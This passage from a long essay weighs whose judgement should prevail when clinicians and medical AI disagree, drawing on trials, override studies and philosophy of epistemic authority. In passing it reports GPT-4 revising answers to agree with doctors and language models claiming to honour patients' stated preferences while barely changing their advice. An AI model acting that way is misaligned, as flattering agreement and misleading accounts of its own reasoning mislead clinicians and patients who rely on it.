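| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so figures can only be compared within a row. In every row, doctors scored higher with the AI than without it, though only slightly in the first, and the AI alone scored higher still. In Everett's trial, however, the gap between the AI alone and the physicians using it was small enough to be due to chance, and the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), shows that the AI's score is based on only 30 graded responses.

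In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right in 178 responses, but the doctor ended up with a correct answer in only 85 of them. Just one of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The doctors' caution lost far more correct answers than it saved. However, the comparison group had no reference sources, so a textbook might have produced part of the improvement.

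The pattern extends beyond language models. *RareLens* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when that was the AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about an experiment with 227 radiologists. An AI outperformed 78% of them at reading chest X-rays, but they gave its output too little weight, so on average its help did not make them more accurate. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases where it is confident and giving the rest to radiologists.

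*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, a small study of fetal brain scans, is an exception. The AI alone was 97% accurate, senior doctors alone 96.8% and the two together 98.1%. The doctors stated how confident they were and a formula averaged their figure with the AI's, so they did not decide how much to trust the AI. The combination got only about one more case in 100 right than either alone, but Meehl would have recognised the method, since the expert supplied one piece of evidence and a rule combined it with the rest.

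Two opinions help most when they are wrong on different cases, which requires some independence. Everett's system had instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but it didn't reliably follow them. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it had already received them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

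Like the experiments on wrong advice, most of these trials used prepared cases and models that newer ones have since surpassed. A better model would probably raise the figures in the last column of the table, so doctors who kept filtering its advice in the same way would lose more by doing so.

Doctors may gain most from AI when their usual mistake is to leave something out. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time when working alone and 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations. Their mistakes were mostly omitted tests, treatments or safety checks, and they could add a forgotten test without giving up any judgement of their own. The study measured agreement with guidelines, so it doesn't show that patients would have done better.

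### Overrides on real wards

Hospitals rarely know how their staff's overrides turn out. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one US hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. The data fit two explanations: they may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Some radiologists still rejected half of its findings years later, while others accepted nearly all.

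To count how often overriding the AI fixed an error and how often it introduced one, the researchers would need to know whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the repeat scans that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates stayed about the same after the AI came into use.

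The best-known evidence that responding to an alert saves lives has a similar weakness. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert, at five US hospitals. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

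The study did not randomize how promptly clinicians responded. They may have confirmed alerts faster on well-staffed wards or in patients with typical signs of sepsis, and those patients might have done better anyway. The researchers could not adjust for what doctors noticed at the bedside but did not record. The comparison also included only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out those who received antibiotics because of a false alarm. Because clinicians assessed patients before confirming an alert, the study supports assessing a patient promptly when an alert appears. That requires much less deference to the machine than starting treatment because a score is high.

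### When obedience is justified

Following the machine is easiest to justify when the task is narrow. An AED sorts heart rhythms into shockable and non-shockable, and experts can check the recordings afterwards. Treating sepsis involves many linked decisions. The model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases, so its average accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would do where doctors would most want help. Doctors often manage those cases badly too, so the model's weakness is not enough reason to trust the doctor instead.

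Following the machine also tends to work better when time is short. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that in Las Vegas casinos, 74% of people survived a witnessed collapse if they got the first shock within three minutes, compared with 49% if it came later. A bystander who stops to think about the AED's advice uses up some of that time and learns nothing. A doctor reading a biopsy report usually has hours or days, and can order another test instead of choosing between the machine's answer and their own.

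The machine must also have proved accurate on patients similar to the one being treated. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children, found that an AED's algorithm recognised 97% of episodes of ordinary ventricular fibrillation but only two of six episodes of rapid ventricular tachycardia, another dangerous rhythm. A bystander should still follow the AED because they have no better information, but a paramedic who can read the heart rhythm on the screen has grounds to disagree with it.

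After a software update, an earlier validation may no longer apply. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians' accuracy on a chest pain case rose by about 18 percentage points after they saw GPT-4's advice. Throughout the study, GPT-4 recommended the correct first step, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. By May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes answered the same prompt by suggesting a stress test within two or three days.

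Finally, somebody has to be able to notice when the machine fails. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a man whose AED mistook faint waves from the upper chambers of his heart for ventricular fibrillation and shocked him. The researchers found the error because the device had stored the recording of his heart rhythm. A faulty glucose sensor stores only its own wrong readings, so the wearer has to catch the error with a finger-prick test.

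## Whose judgement should prevail when the clinician and the system disagree?

A hospital can count good and bad overrides to learn which policy works best on average, but a doctor who disagrees with the software has to decide about one patient. Philosophers dispute whose judgement should prevail in that situation. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) apply the main answers to an invented case they drafted with help from clinical experts.

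A 75-year-old arrives in the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. The hospital's software, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners), which stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker would give no anticoagulants and monitor the patient closely. Untreated pulmonary embolism kills as many as 30% of patients, but a clot this small may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The patient seems stable and is worried about taking blood thinners again after bad experiences with them.

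PE-TER is a hypothetical system. Pozzi and colleagues assume that it recommends treatments about as well as clinicians do, and that the hospital has used it for more than five years. The first assumption matters because some of the philosophers they criticise had in mind a system that performs better than humans.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how an authority differs from an adviser. Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and decides. If the neighbours then treat the decision as one more argument to weigh against their old ones, they might as well not have gone. The decision is supposed to replace the arguments it settles, which Raz called preemption. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position than you to know the truth about a subject, and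 on Zagzebski's view their judgement replaces your own reasons for and against a belief and is not merely added to them. (Algorithmic authority describes how people do treat an output. Raz and Zagzebski asked when people ought to treat a judgement that way.)

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for preemption, the view that the system's output should replace the doctor's own reasons. On this argument, a doctor who copies a system with a better track record gets the system's success rate, and mixing in their own opinion can only lower it. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the doctor gives the system's output heavy weight but still considers other reasons.

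Some invented figures show how much the two views differ. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, we would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69%. A doctor who replaces her own opinion with the system's output will be 90% sure of that output. If she considers both opinions, she will still side with the system, but she will be only 69% sure, which may be too little to justify a dangerous treatment.

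The total evidence view can also favour the doctor. Suppose she is 95% sure in a particular case, and is right 95% of the time when she feels this sure. Taken separately, the odds are 19 to 1 for her answer and 9 to 1 for the system's. Combined, they give the system a 32% chance of being right (9/28). This result depends on whether she can tell her good judgements from her bad ones. If she can't, preemption is the better policy.

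Even on Raz's account, an authority's decision replaces only the reasons the authority was supposed to consider. The sepsis alert did not factor in the patient's dialysis catheter, so it gave Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, no reason to disregard the catheter.

Lange similarly concludes that the user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

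At least two of them apply to the lung clot case. Parker is as reliable as PE-TER, and she has seen the patient and heard about the earlier trouble with blood thinners. A third may apply, because Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares this patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding.

Lange's fourth ground is rather easy to satisfy, though, because a doctor nearly always knows something the software doesn't. Paul Meehl's worry that experts find too many exceptions to statistical predictions applies here too.

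### Can a system be an authority if it cannot answer for its reasons?

Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would probably exclude present systems. Lange and the philosopher Rico Hauswald favour a definition based on what an authority does for other people. A system qualifies if it is in a far better position to get the answer right and can help a user do so. Lange also argues that some systems seem so plainly to do an authority's job that we should drop any definition that excludes them.

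Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) disagree, arguing in *Experts or Authorities?* that high accuracy does not amount to genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a philosophy thesis, objects to Hauswald's general approach because stretching human concepts to fit AI, it argues, does little to answer the important questions about AI.

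Part of this dispute is about terminology. A thermometer's reading ought to replace a nurse's guess about a patient's temperature, although the thermometer has no understanding of fever. So a device can displace a person's reasons without being an expert. But a specialist who disagrees with Parker can also explain why, listen to her account of the patient, change the recommendation and be held responsible afterwards.

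Much of this literature concerns image classifiers and similar models, which return only a label or a score. A current language model will give reasons on request and may revise its answer when a doctor mentions a new fact. This makes it more like a clinician, but nobody can hold it responsible for the result, however good its reasons are. Those reasons may also not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a revision may be mere agreement with the doctor, which GPT-4 seemed prone to in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

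Pozzi and colleagues would rather not treat either the clinician or the system as an authority. They use Arnon Keren's definition, in which an authority's word gives us a reason to disregard other relevant evidence. They think very few medical systems produce output that can be relied on alone, and their example of one that does is software that checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes. They also think it would be a mistake to give the doctor this kind of authority, because she would then have no reason to learn from the system.

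### When the doctor ought to agree

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading them, because the expert knows more and makes fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, if a system outperforms the expert in both respects, the doctor has an epistemic obligation, other things being equal, to align her verdict with the system's.

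Bjerring and Busch argue that if nobody can explain why a system recommends a treatment, the doctor cannot give the patient the understanding needed to share in the decision. A doctor who meets the obligation to follow the system therefore fails to practise patient-centred medicine. They find this conflict unwelcome but do not resolve it. They do mention several things that might excuse a doctor from following the system, including practical know-how that no one can encode, a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care, and a recommendation that clashes with the patient's values.

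Bjerring and Busch's argument does not oblige Parker to prescribe the full dose, because the obligation arises only when the system is superior, and PE-TER is merely comparable. Even if it were superior, the patient's fear of bleeding might be a good enough excuse for not following it. Pozzi and colleagues treat Bjerring and Busch as leading defenders of deference, but this case does little to weaken a position that was never meant to cover it.

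Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) discuss a disagreement between equals, in which a dermatologist diagnoses one skin disease and an algorithm diagnoses another with similar confidence. Philosophers call two people who are equally competent to judge a question epistemic peers. Under the equal-weight view, you should become less confident when you learn that a peer disagrees, while under the steadfast view you may keep your conclusion. Grote and Berens do not settle that debate. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens think deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians.

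They still find it troubling because the dermatologist cannot see how the algorithm reached its answer, and its 80% confidence may not mean the same as hers, since many models are overconfident. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) compares a doctor in this position to a novice listening to two experts who contradict each other. The doctor is an expert herself, but she can examine only her own reasoning.

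For the lung clot, the equal-weight view tells Parker to be less sure about withholding the drug. It doesn't tell her to prescribe it.

### When the doctor has the last word

Under many official guidelines, a human should be able to overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues quote several, including a 2025 international guideline that calls for people to overrule AI predictions "when necessary". One version of this position lets clinicians reject any output they cannot verify.

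The main argument for letting the clinician's judgement prevail concerns responsibility, and it has wide support. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, found that most authors expect physicians to keep both their epistemic authority and their responsibility. Lennartz and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, asked 229 patients whose diagnosis should count if a physician and an AI disagreed. Two-thirds chose the physician, six people (2.6%) chose the AI, and most of the rest were undecided. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients and physicians both wanted a physician to remain responsible, but the physicians pointed out that they would be answering for tools whose design they don't control.

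A right to overrule the system does not help anyone decide when to use it. Parker may choose monitoring or the full dose, and "when necessary" fits either decision. Pozzi and colleagues add that a doctor might reject a good recommendation out of a general dislike of algorithms, and that overriding can make results worse. They cite the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They know of little research on patients harmed by similar overrides.

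Rejecting whatever the clinician can't verify is a clearer rule, but a bad one for much of medicine. Under this rule, Parker would ignore PE-TER's comparison with thousands of earlier patients because she could not make it herself.

### Asking another doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement": if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis, the doctor must consult another physician. If the system agrees, nobody needs to do anything more.

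They argue that two physicians can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence, but a doctor can't persuade a diagnostic system. She could change its settings until it gave a sensible answer, but then it would no longer be a check on her. She therefore can't confirm the output or explain why she rejects it, although the decision is hers.

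Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They say the first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but most doctors would surely take the diagnosis seriously and look at the case again. The example is therefore a better argument against automatically deferring to the system than against counting its opinion as evidence.

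The rule can improve accuracy as well as responsibility. In the invented 100 cases above, the doctor and the system disagree 26 times. A second doctor who is also right 80% of the time, judging independently, would settle about 21 of those cases correctly. Adding the 72 cases in which the first doctor and the system were both right gives 93 correct answers, compared with 90 from always following the system.

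Jongsma and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* (2022) that the doctor also needs a justification when she and the system agree, because both may be wrong. In the invented figures, both are wrong in only two of the 74 cases of agreement, so it makes sense to use scarce second opinions on disagreements. But real mistakes are often related. Hildt notes that in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest calls, the dispatchers and the network missed the same patients, although the network missed fewer. Agreement is much less reassuring when errors overlap like that. A doctor may also look at the machine's answer first and fit her own diagnosis to it. Kempt and Nagel suggest that a system that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis could prevent this.

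They wrote the rule for diagnosis, but Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and find two problems. Waiting for a second doctor could delay urgent care, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The delay seems a weak objection here because the patient is stable and Parker was planning to watch them anyway, so Parker has time to ring a colleague. The second problem is real, but doctors sometimes seek a second opinion to find another option.

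Pozzi and colleagues do not want a standard procedure. They suggest that Parker might reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She would then have learned from PE-TER without obeying it. Hirmiz (2024) describes a similar role in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, calling assistive AI an "epistemic nudge" rather than a superior, peer or inferior.

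It is sensible to use the system as a prompt to think again, but a compromise is not right just because it is in the middle. The short course might give too little protection against the clot and still cause a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues also criticise overruling for leaving too much to the doctor's discretion, but having no procedure leaves her at least as much.

### Facts, probabilities and what matters to the patient

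More usefully, they suggest asking whether the disagreement is over evidence, how much weight it deserves, or values. A slightly different division, into facts, probabilities and what matters to the patient, makes it easier to see where each position works.

Suppose Parker thought the scan was normal and PE-TER detected a clot. They disagree about a fact, so one of them is wrong. Parker can reasonably defer to PE-TER if it has proved better at reading such scans, though it is better still to get a second opinion if a radiologist is available. She is justified in overruling the system if she knows something relevant that it lacked. If the record omits the earlier bleeding, for example, she should enter it and run PE-TER again. This differs from adjusting the settings until the answer suits her, because the bleeding really happened.

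More tests can also settle a factual dispute. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach problem, while the hospital's AI reports a high probability of a heart problem. The doctor can test the heart without anyone first deciding who has authority.

Parker and PE-TER might instead agree on every fact in the record but disagree about how likely the clot is to cause serious harm. Parker might say 2% and PE-TER 6%. No test today can show who is right, and neither can one patient's outcome, so a long record of past forecasts is most valuable here. If PE-TER's estimates are well calibrated and Parker has never checked hers, she should move most of the way towards 6%. If both have good records, they can combine their figures. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "peer model" that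 adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the totals. In this case, that means averaging the two figures, which gives 4%. A second doctor can contribute another estimate but can't settle the disagreement, and there is little reason to overrule PE-TER's estimate unless Parker has information that it left out.

Finally, the two could agree on the probabilities and still recommend different treatments. Let *r* be the amount by which anticoagulants reduce the chance of serious harm from the clot, and *b* the amount by which they raise the chance of a serious bleed. Let *C* and *B* be how bad each outcome would be for this patient. The drug is worth taking when

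*r* × *C* > *b* × *B*.

With invented values of *r* = 4% and *b* = 3%, a patient who considers the two outcomes equally bad should take the drug. A patient who has already had a severe bleed, and thinks another would be twice as bad as harm from the clot, should not, because doubling the weight on bleeding makes it 6 against 4 for the clot. Pozzi and colleagues note that PE-TER and Parker may both be cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeding.

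None of the three positions provides a way to find the answer here. Deferring to PE-TER would mean adopting whatever weights its recommendation contains, and a second doctor would know no better than Parker how much this patient fears a bleed. Parker may overrule the system, but only on the patient's behalf and after asking the patient.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) warns against asking patients to choose between rival authorities they can't assess. This is a fair objection to making the patient decide whether 2% or 6% is the better estimate, but it doesn't apply to asking which outcome the patient fears more.

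### Would a more accurate system settle it?

A defence of the doctor's judgement should not depend on the machine being mediocre. To the claim that the argument will disappear once systems are accurate enough, Pozzi and colleagues answer that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs. This answer is less convincing than it was, because in the kidney disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 alone was right about twice as often as the doctors working without it, though only on written cases.

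Better systems do weaken the case for a second opinion. If the system's accuracy is *a*, and both doctors are right 80% of the time and err independently, the share of right answers under Kempt and Nagel's rule is

0.64 + 0.32*a*.

Consulting a second doctor improves on following the system alone only if the system is right less than about 94% of the time. If the system is right 99% of the time, consulting a second doctor lowers accuracy to about 96%, which adds roughly three mistakes per 100 patients. The 94% threshold would be lower if the doctors tended to make the same mistakes.

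Kempt and Nagel reject the argument from accuracy. They say accuracy can decide a disagreement in one side's favour, but only reasons can resolve it, and without reasons nobody can take responsibility for a mistake. As a counterexample, they mention that doctors prescribe drugs on the evidence of trials even when no one fully understands how the drugs work, and that society has rules for compensating people who suffer side effects. It is hard to see why a patient should accept a higher risk of misdiagnosis so that a particular doctor can explain the mistake afterwards. A hospital could make somebody responsible for choosing the system, testing it and watching for failures.

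So if a system were accurate enough for patients like this one, the doctor should generally defer to it on facts and, to a large extent, on probabilities, but would still have to check whether it had missed something.

Accuracy is a much weaker reason to defer to the system on treatment recommendations. Pozzi and colleagues remark that the word "accuracy" hardly applies to these recommendations, because there may be no single correct one to compare them with. Even if PE-TER estimated both risks perfectly, a patient who dreads another bleed could refuse the drug and another patient with the same risks could take it, without either making a mistake.

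## What changes between the doctor, the patient and the family?

In shared decision-making, the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes values and circumstances. A system that recommends a treatment, like PE-TER in the lung clot case, also has values built into it. Unless somebody asks the patient, those values come from the people who built the software or chose its settings, and the doctor and patient may not notice them.

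### One cancer risk, two reasonable decisions

Suppose that software examines a scan and estimates a 10% chance that a spot is cancer. Surgeons can remove a sample now (a biopsy), or the patient can wait and have another scan in three months. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *M* how bad it would be for this patient to miss a cancer, and *S* how bad it would be to have surgery for nothing. Surgery is the better choice when

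*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *S*.

If the chance of cancer is 10%, a biopsy is the better choice for a patient who thinks a missed cancer is more than nine times as bad as needless surgery. A woman whose sister died after a late diagnosis might think it 20 times as bad, so she should have the biopsy (0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). A man who nearly died of an infection after his last operation might think it only five times as bad, so he should wait (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 0.9).

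The formula can also be used to work back from a cut-off to the relative harms it implies. Software that recommends surgery above a cut-off *t* treats a missed cancer as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as needless surgery, so a cut-off of 10% makes it nine times as bad. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about a commentary by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues, uses 80% as an example of a cut-off for further investigation. Taken literally, that would make a needless procedure four times as bad as a missed cancer, which few patients would accept. A programmer might choose 80% because it sounds cautious, without realising that it implies this weighting.

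Creel and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, the software applies a fixed cut-off and shows the doctor only its recommendation. In the second, it sets a personal cut-off from the patient's answers to a questionnaire. In the third, it gives the doctor the probability, and the doctor and patient decide what to do. They favour the third. So did patients in focus groups at two universities, who did not want software to leave the doctor out.

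### Ranking treatments by survival

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made a related argument about cancer treatment. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by how well they prolonged life, so the list did not reflect the preferences of a patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects. McDougall also worried that doctors and patients would take the list as the correct answer and not realise they had a choice to make about values. Medicine could then return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what was best for the patient.

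A doctor could go through the list with the patient and ignore the order. McDougall thought this was not enough, because the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives her some support, since experts moved a long way towards a number the AI had shown them. A patient with no medical training would probably find it harder to disregard a green label.

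McDougall's solution was value-flexible design, in which the software ranks the options by the individual patient's goals, so two patients with the same tumour could get different rankings. Designers already had a method called value-sensitive design, which builds human values into technology, but they mostly applied it to values that a whole community shares.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused advice with decision-making, because Watson only advised and people still made the decision. That is true of the software, but an organisation can easily turn advice into something closer to an order, as happened with the sepsis alerts and length-of-stay forecasts described earlier.

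In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) tried to clarify the dispute by separating two kinds of autonomy. How Watson presents its results may affect decisional autonomy, roughly the patient's ability to reach a decision that reflects their own values. A patient who takes "green" to mean "medically correct" has lost some decisional autonomy. How Watson produces its knowledge may affect practical autonomy, the ability to act on a decision. For example, if the system has no evidence on a gentler treatment, the patient may never hear of it.

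Debrabander and Mertes also proposed measuring value-congruence, which is whether patients end up with the option that fits what they said they cared about, in patients whose doctors use a recommendation system. Researchers already measure this for patient decision aids, such as leaflets comparing treatments. The published studies of Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with a hospital's cancer team, and even perfect agreement would not show that the treatment suited the patient. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review, found 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%.

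### Can a language model adapt to the patient?

A language model seems able to adapt to a patient's values, because the doctor can type in what the patient wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on one cancer case and one heart case. Some versions of the cases included a statement from the patient, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

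When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. A hospital's choice of AI supplier could therefore make its patients' care more or less aggressive without anyone discussing it.

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. When the preference clearly called for more or less aggressive care, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, Claude's and GPT-5.2's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time. Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering did not help. Scoring each treatment against those values seemed to help slightly, but the difference could have been chance.

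A small change is not always a fault, because a person with chest pain may need the same tests whatever they prefer. An answer that mentions the patient's wishes but barely reflects them is more worrying. A patient who reads "since you want to avoid side effects" will assume that the advice would have been different otherwise. Basu used only two cases, and all four models now have successors, so the exact figures matter less than the method. A doctor can use a version of it during a consultation by asking the model what it would recommend to a patient who wanted the opposite. If the answer is the same, the patient's values probably made no difference.

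### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

Patients who learn that their doctor disagreed with an AI's reading may think less of the doctor, depending on whether the doctor judged the risk to be higher or lower than the AI did. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Participants read a report that gave the radiologist's reading, either alone or alongside one from a fictional system called LungDetect AI. One reading described a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and advised a repeat scan in six months. The other described a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk and advised another scan immediately. Participants then chose which scan they wanted and rated the radiologist.

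| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Chose immediate scan | Agreement with radiologist (1–6) | Rating of radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 37.0% | 4.57 | 7.45 |
| Wait | Wait | 36.7% | 4.55 | 7.55 |
| Wait | Scan now | 52.1% | 4.01 | 6.82 |
| Scan now | Wait | 64.5% | 4.63 | 7.58 |

Participants agreed less with radiologists who recommended less testing than the AI, by about half a point, and rated them 0.6 to 0.8 points lower. They were also less likely to recommend these radiologists to family and friends (6.47 out of 10, compared with 7.24 for the radiologist working alone). Radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI saw no such drop in their scores, and those who agreed with it saw no significant gain.

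In the study by Madanay and colleagues, a warning from either the radiologist or the AI was enough to make many people want an immediate scan, but the radiologist's had more influence. When only the AI advised an immediate scan, the share who wanted one was about 15 percentage points higher than when both advised waiting. When only the radiologist advised it, the share was about 28 points higher. These choices support a more modest conclusion than the paper's suggestion that patients may trust the AI over the clinician when it detects something more. Wanting the scan after either warning is reasonable for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than another test.

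Agreement also varied with how much care people generally want. The researchers classed 650 participants as "maximizers", who generally want everything possible done, and 302 as "minimizers", who prefer to do only what is necessary. Compared with people in the middle, maximizers agreed 0.82 points more with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI did, and 0.47 points less with one who wanted less testing. Minimizers agreed 0.43 points less with the radiologist who wanted more testing, but did not agree significantly more with the one who wanted less.

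None of the participants had a nodule, few would have qualified for this kind of screening, and nobody told them how accurate the radiologist or the AI was. Patients also rarely know their radiologist, so a family doctor they have seen for 20 years might lose less by disagreeing with the AI. But the result gives doctors another reason, besides fear of being sued, to order the extra test whenever the AI suggests it. A patient who would rather avoid needless procedures then gets one because the doctor assumed the patient would want it.

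### Telling patients, and giving them reasons

Patients generally want to know when a doctor uses AI. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a small US study of hospital advisory council members, nearly all participants were White and most had a degree. They strongly agreed that all patients should be informed (4.48 out of 5), were neutral about needing a way to opt out (3.33), and firmly opposed AI making treatment decisions alone (1.38). The survey *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* suggests that patients can support AI checks on doctors and still hold doctors responsible. In it, 48% thought AI should check doctors' judgement, with 20% opposed, and 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI.

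Hospitals have no common format for telling patients that the AI and the radiologist disagree. Madanay and colleagues note that showing patients two conflicting recommendations may burden them with choosing between experts, while showing only one hides a real disagreement. Disclosure can also reduce patients' trust in the doctor. In one experiment they cite, participants thought less of doctors who consulted a computer for a second opinion, but not of doctors who consulted a human expert. This is a poor reason for secrecy, because a patient who finds out later has more reason to be angry. Explaining the disagreement may help, for example if the radiologist says that the AI included a blood vessel in its measurement, but researchers still need to test which explanations work.

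The doctor can give that kind of explanation only when she knows why the system's recommendation differed from hers. With many risk scores, she can tell the patient that the risk is 10% and that past scores have been reliable, but not why this patient scored 10% rather than 4%. She may also not know who chose the cut-off, in which case she can't explain why surgery is recommended at 10%.

*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a harder case from one author's work as a hospital ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth was refusing his antiretroviral drugs. The nurses were distressed by the danger to his health and by the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist explained that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient, but these drugs would have to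 be forced on him twice a day indefinitely and would not help in the long run without his cooperation. The staff could repeat this reasoning to the family.

Byrnes and Robinson then imagine that the nurses had consulted a program trained on past cases and ethicists' verdicts on them. The program might have reached the same conclusion and shown how much weight it gave to the boy's autonomy and to his health. But the nurses still could not have told his parents why autonomy weighed more, because citing the weights would be like explaining a team's victory by saying that it scored more points.

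The objection works well against a program that returns only a verdict or a set of weights. A current language model could produce the ethicist's argument about repeated doses in full. The nurses could then judge the argument and, if they accepted it, give it to the parents as their own. But they can't honestly pass on a conclusion they don't understand as though they had reasons for it.

### Time for the conversation

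AI may also give doctors more time to talk, or start conversations that would otherwise not happen. Northeastern University (2026) describes a pilot study in which a voice assistant asked older emergency patients about their end-of-life wishes. Of 55 patients, 49 completed the conversation, and most were satisfied with it. One researcher hopes such tools will give clinicians more time and "mental space" for empathy. That depends on the hospital, which could instead use the time to have each doctor see more patients.

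Consistency may be the more dependable benefit. A voice assistant can ask every patient the same questions, including those who arrive at 3am or whose doctor dislikes talking about death. Doctors also vary in how well they explain things. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study at one centre using invented intensive care scenarios, found that explanations drafted by AI and revised by physicians received higher ratings. But a family may need a doctor who notices when they have stopped listening, and a study of written explanations can't test that.

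### Guessing for someone who cannot speak

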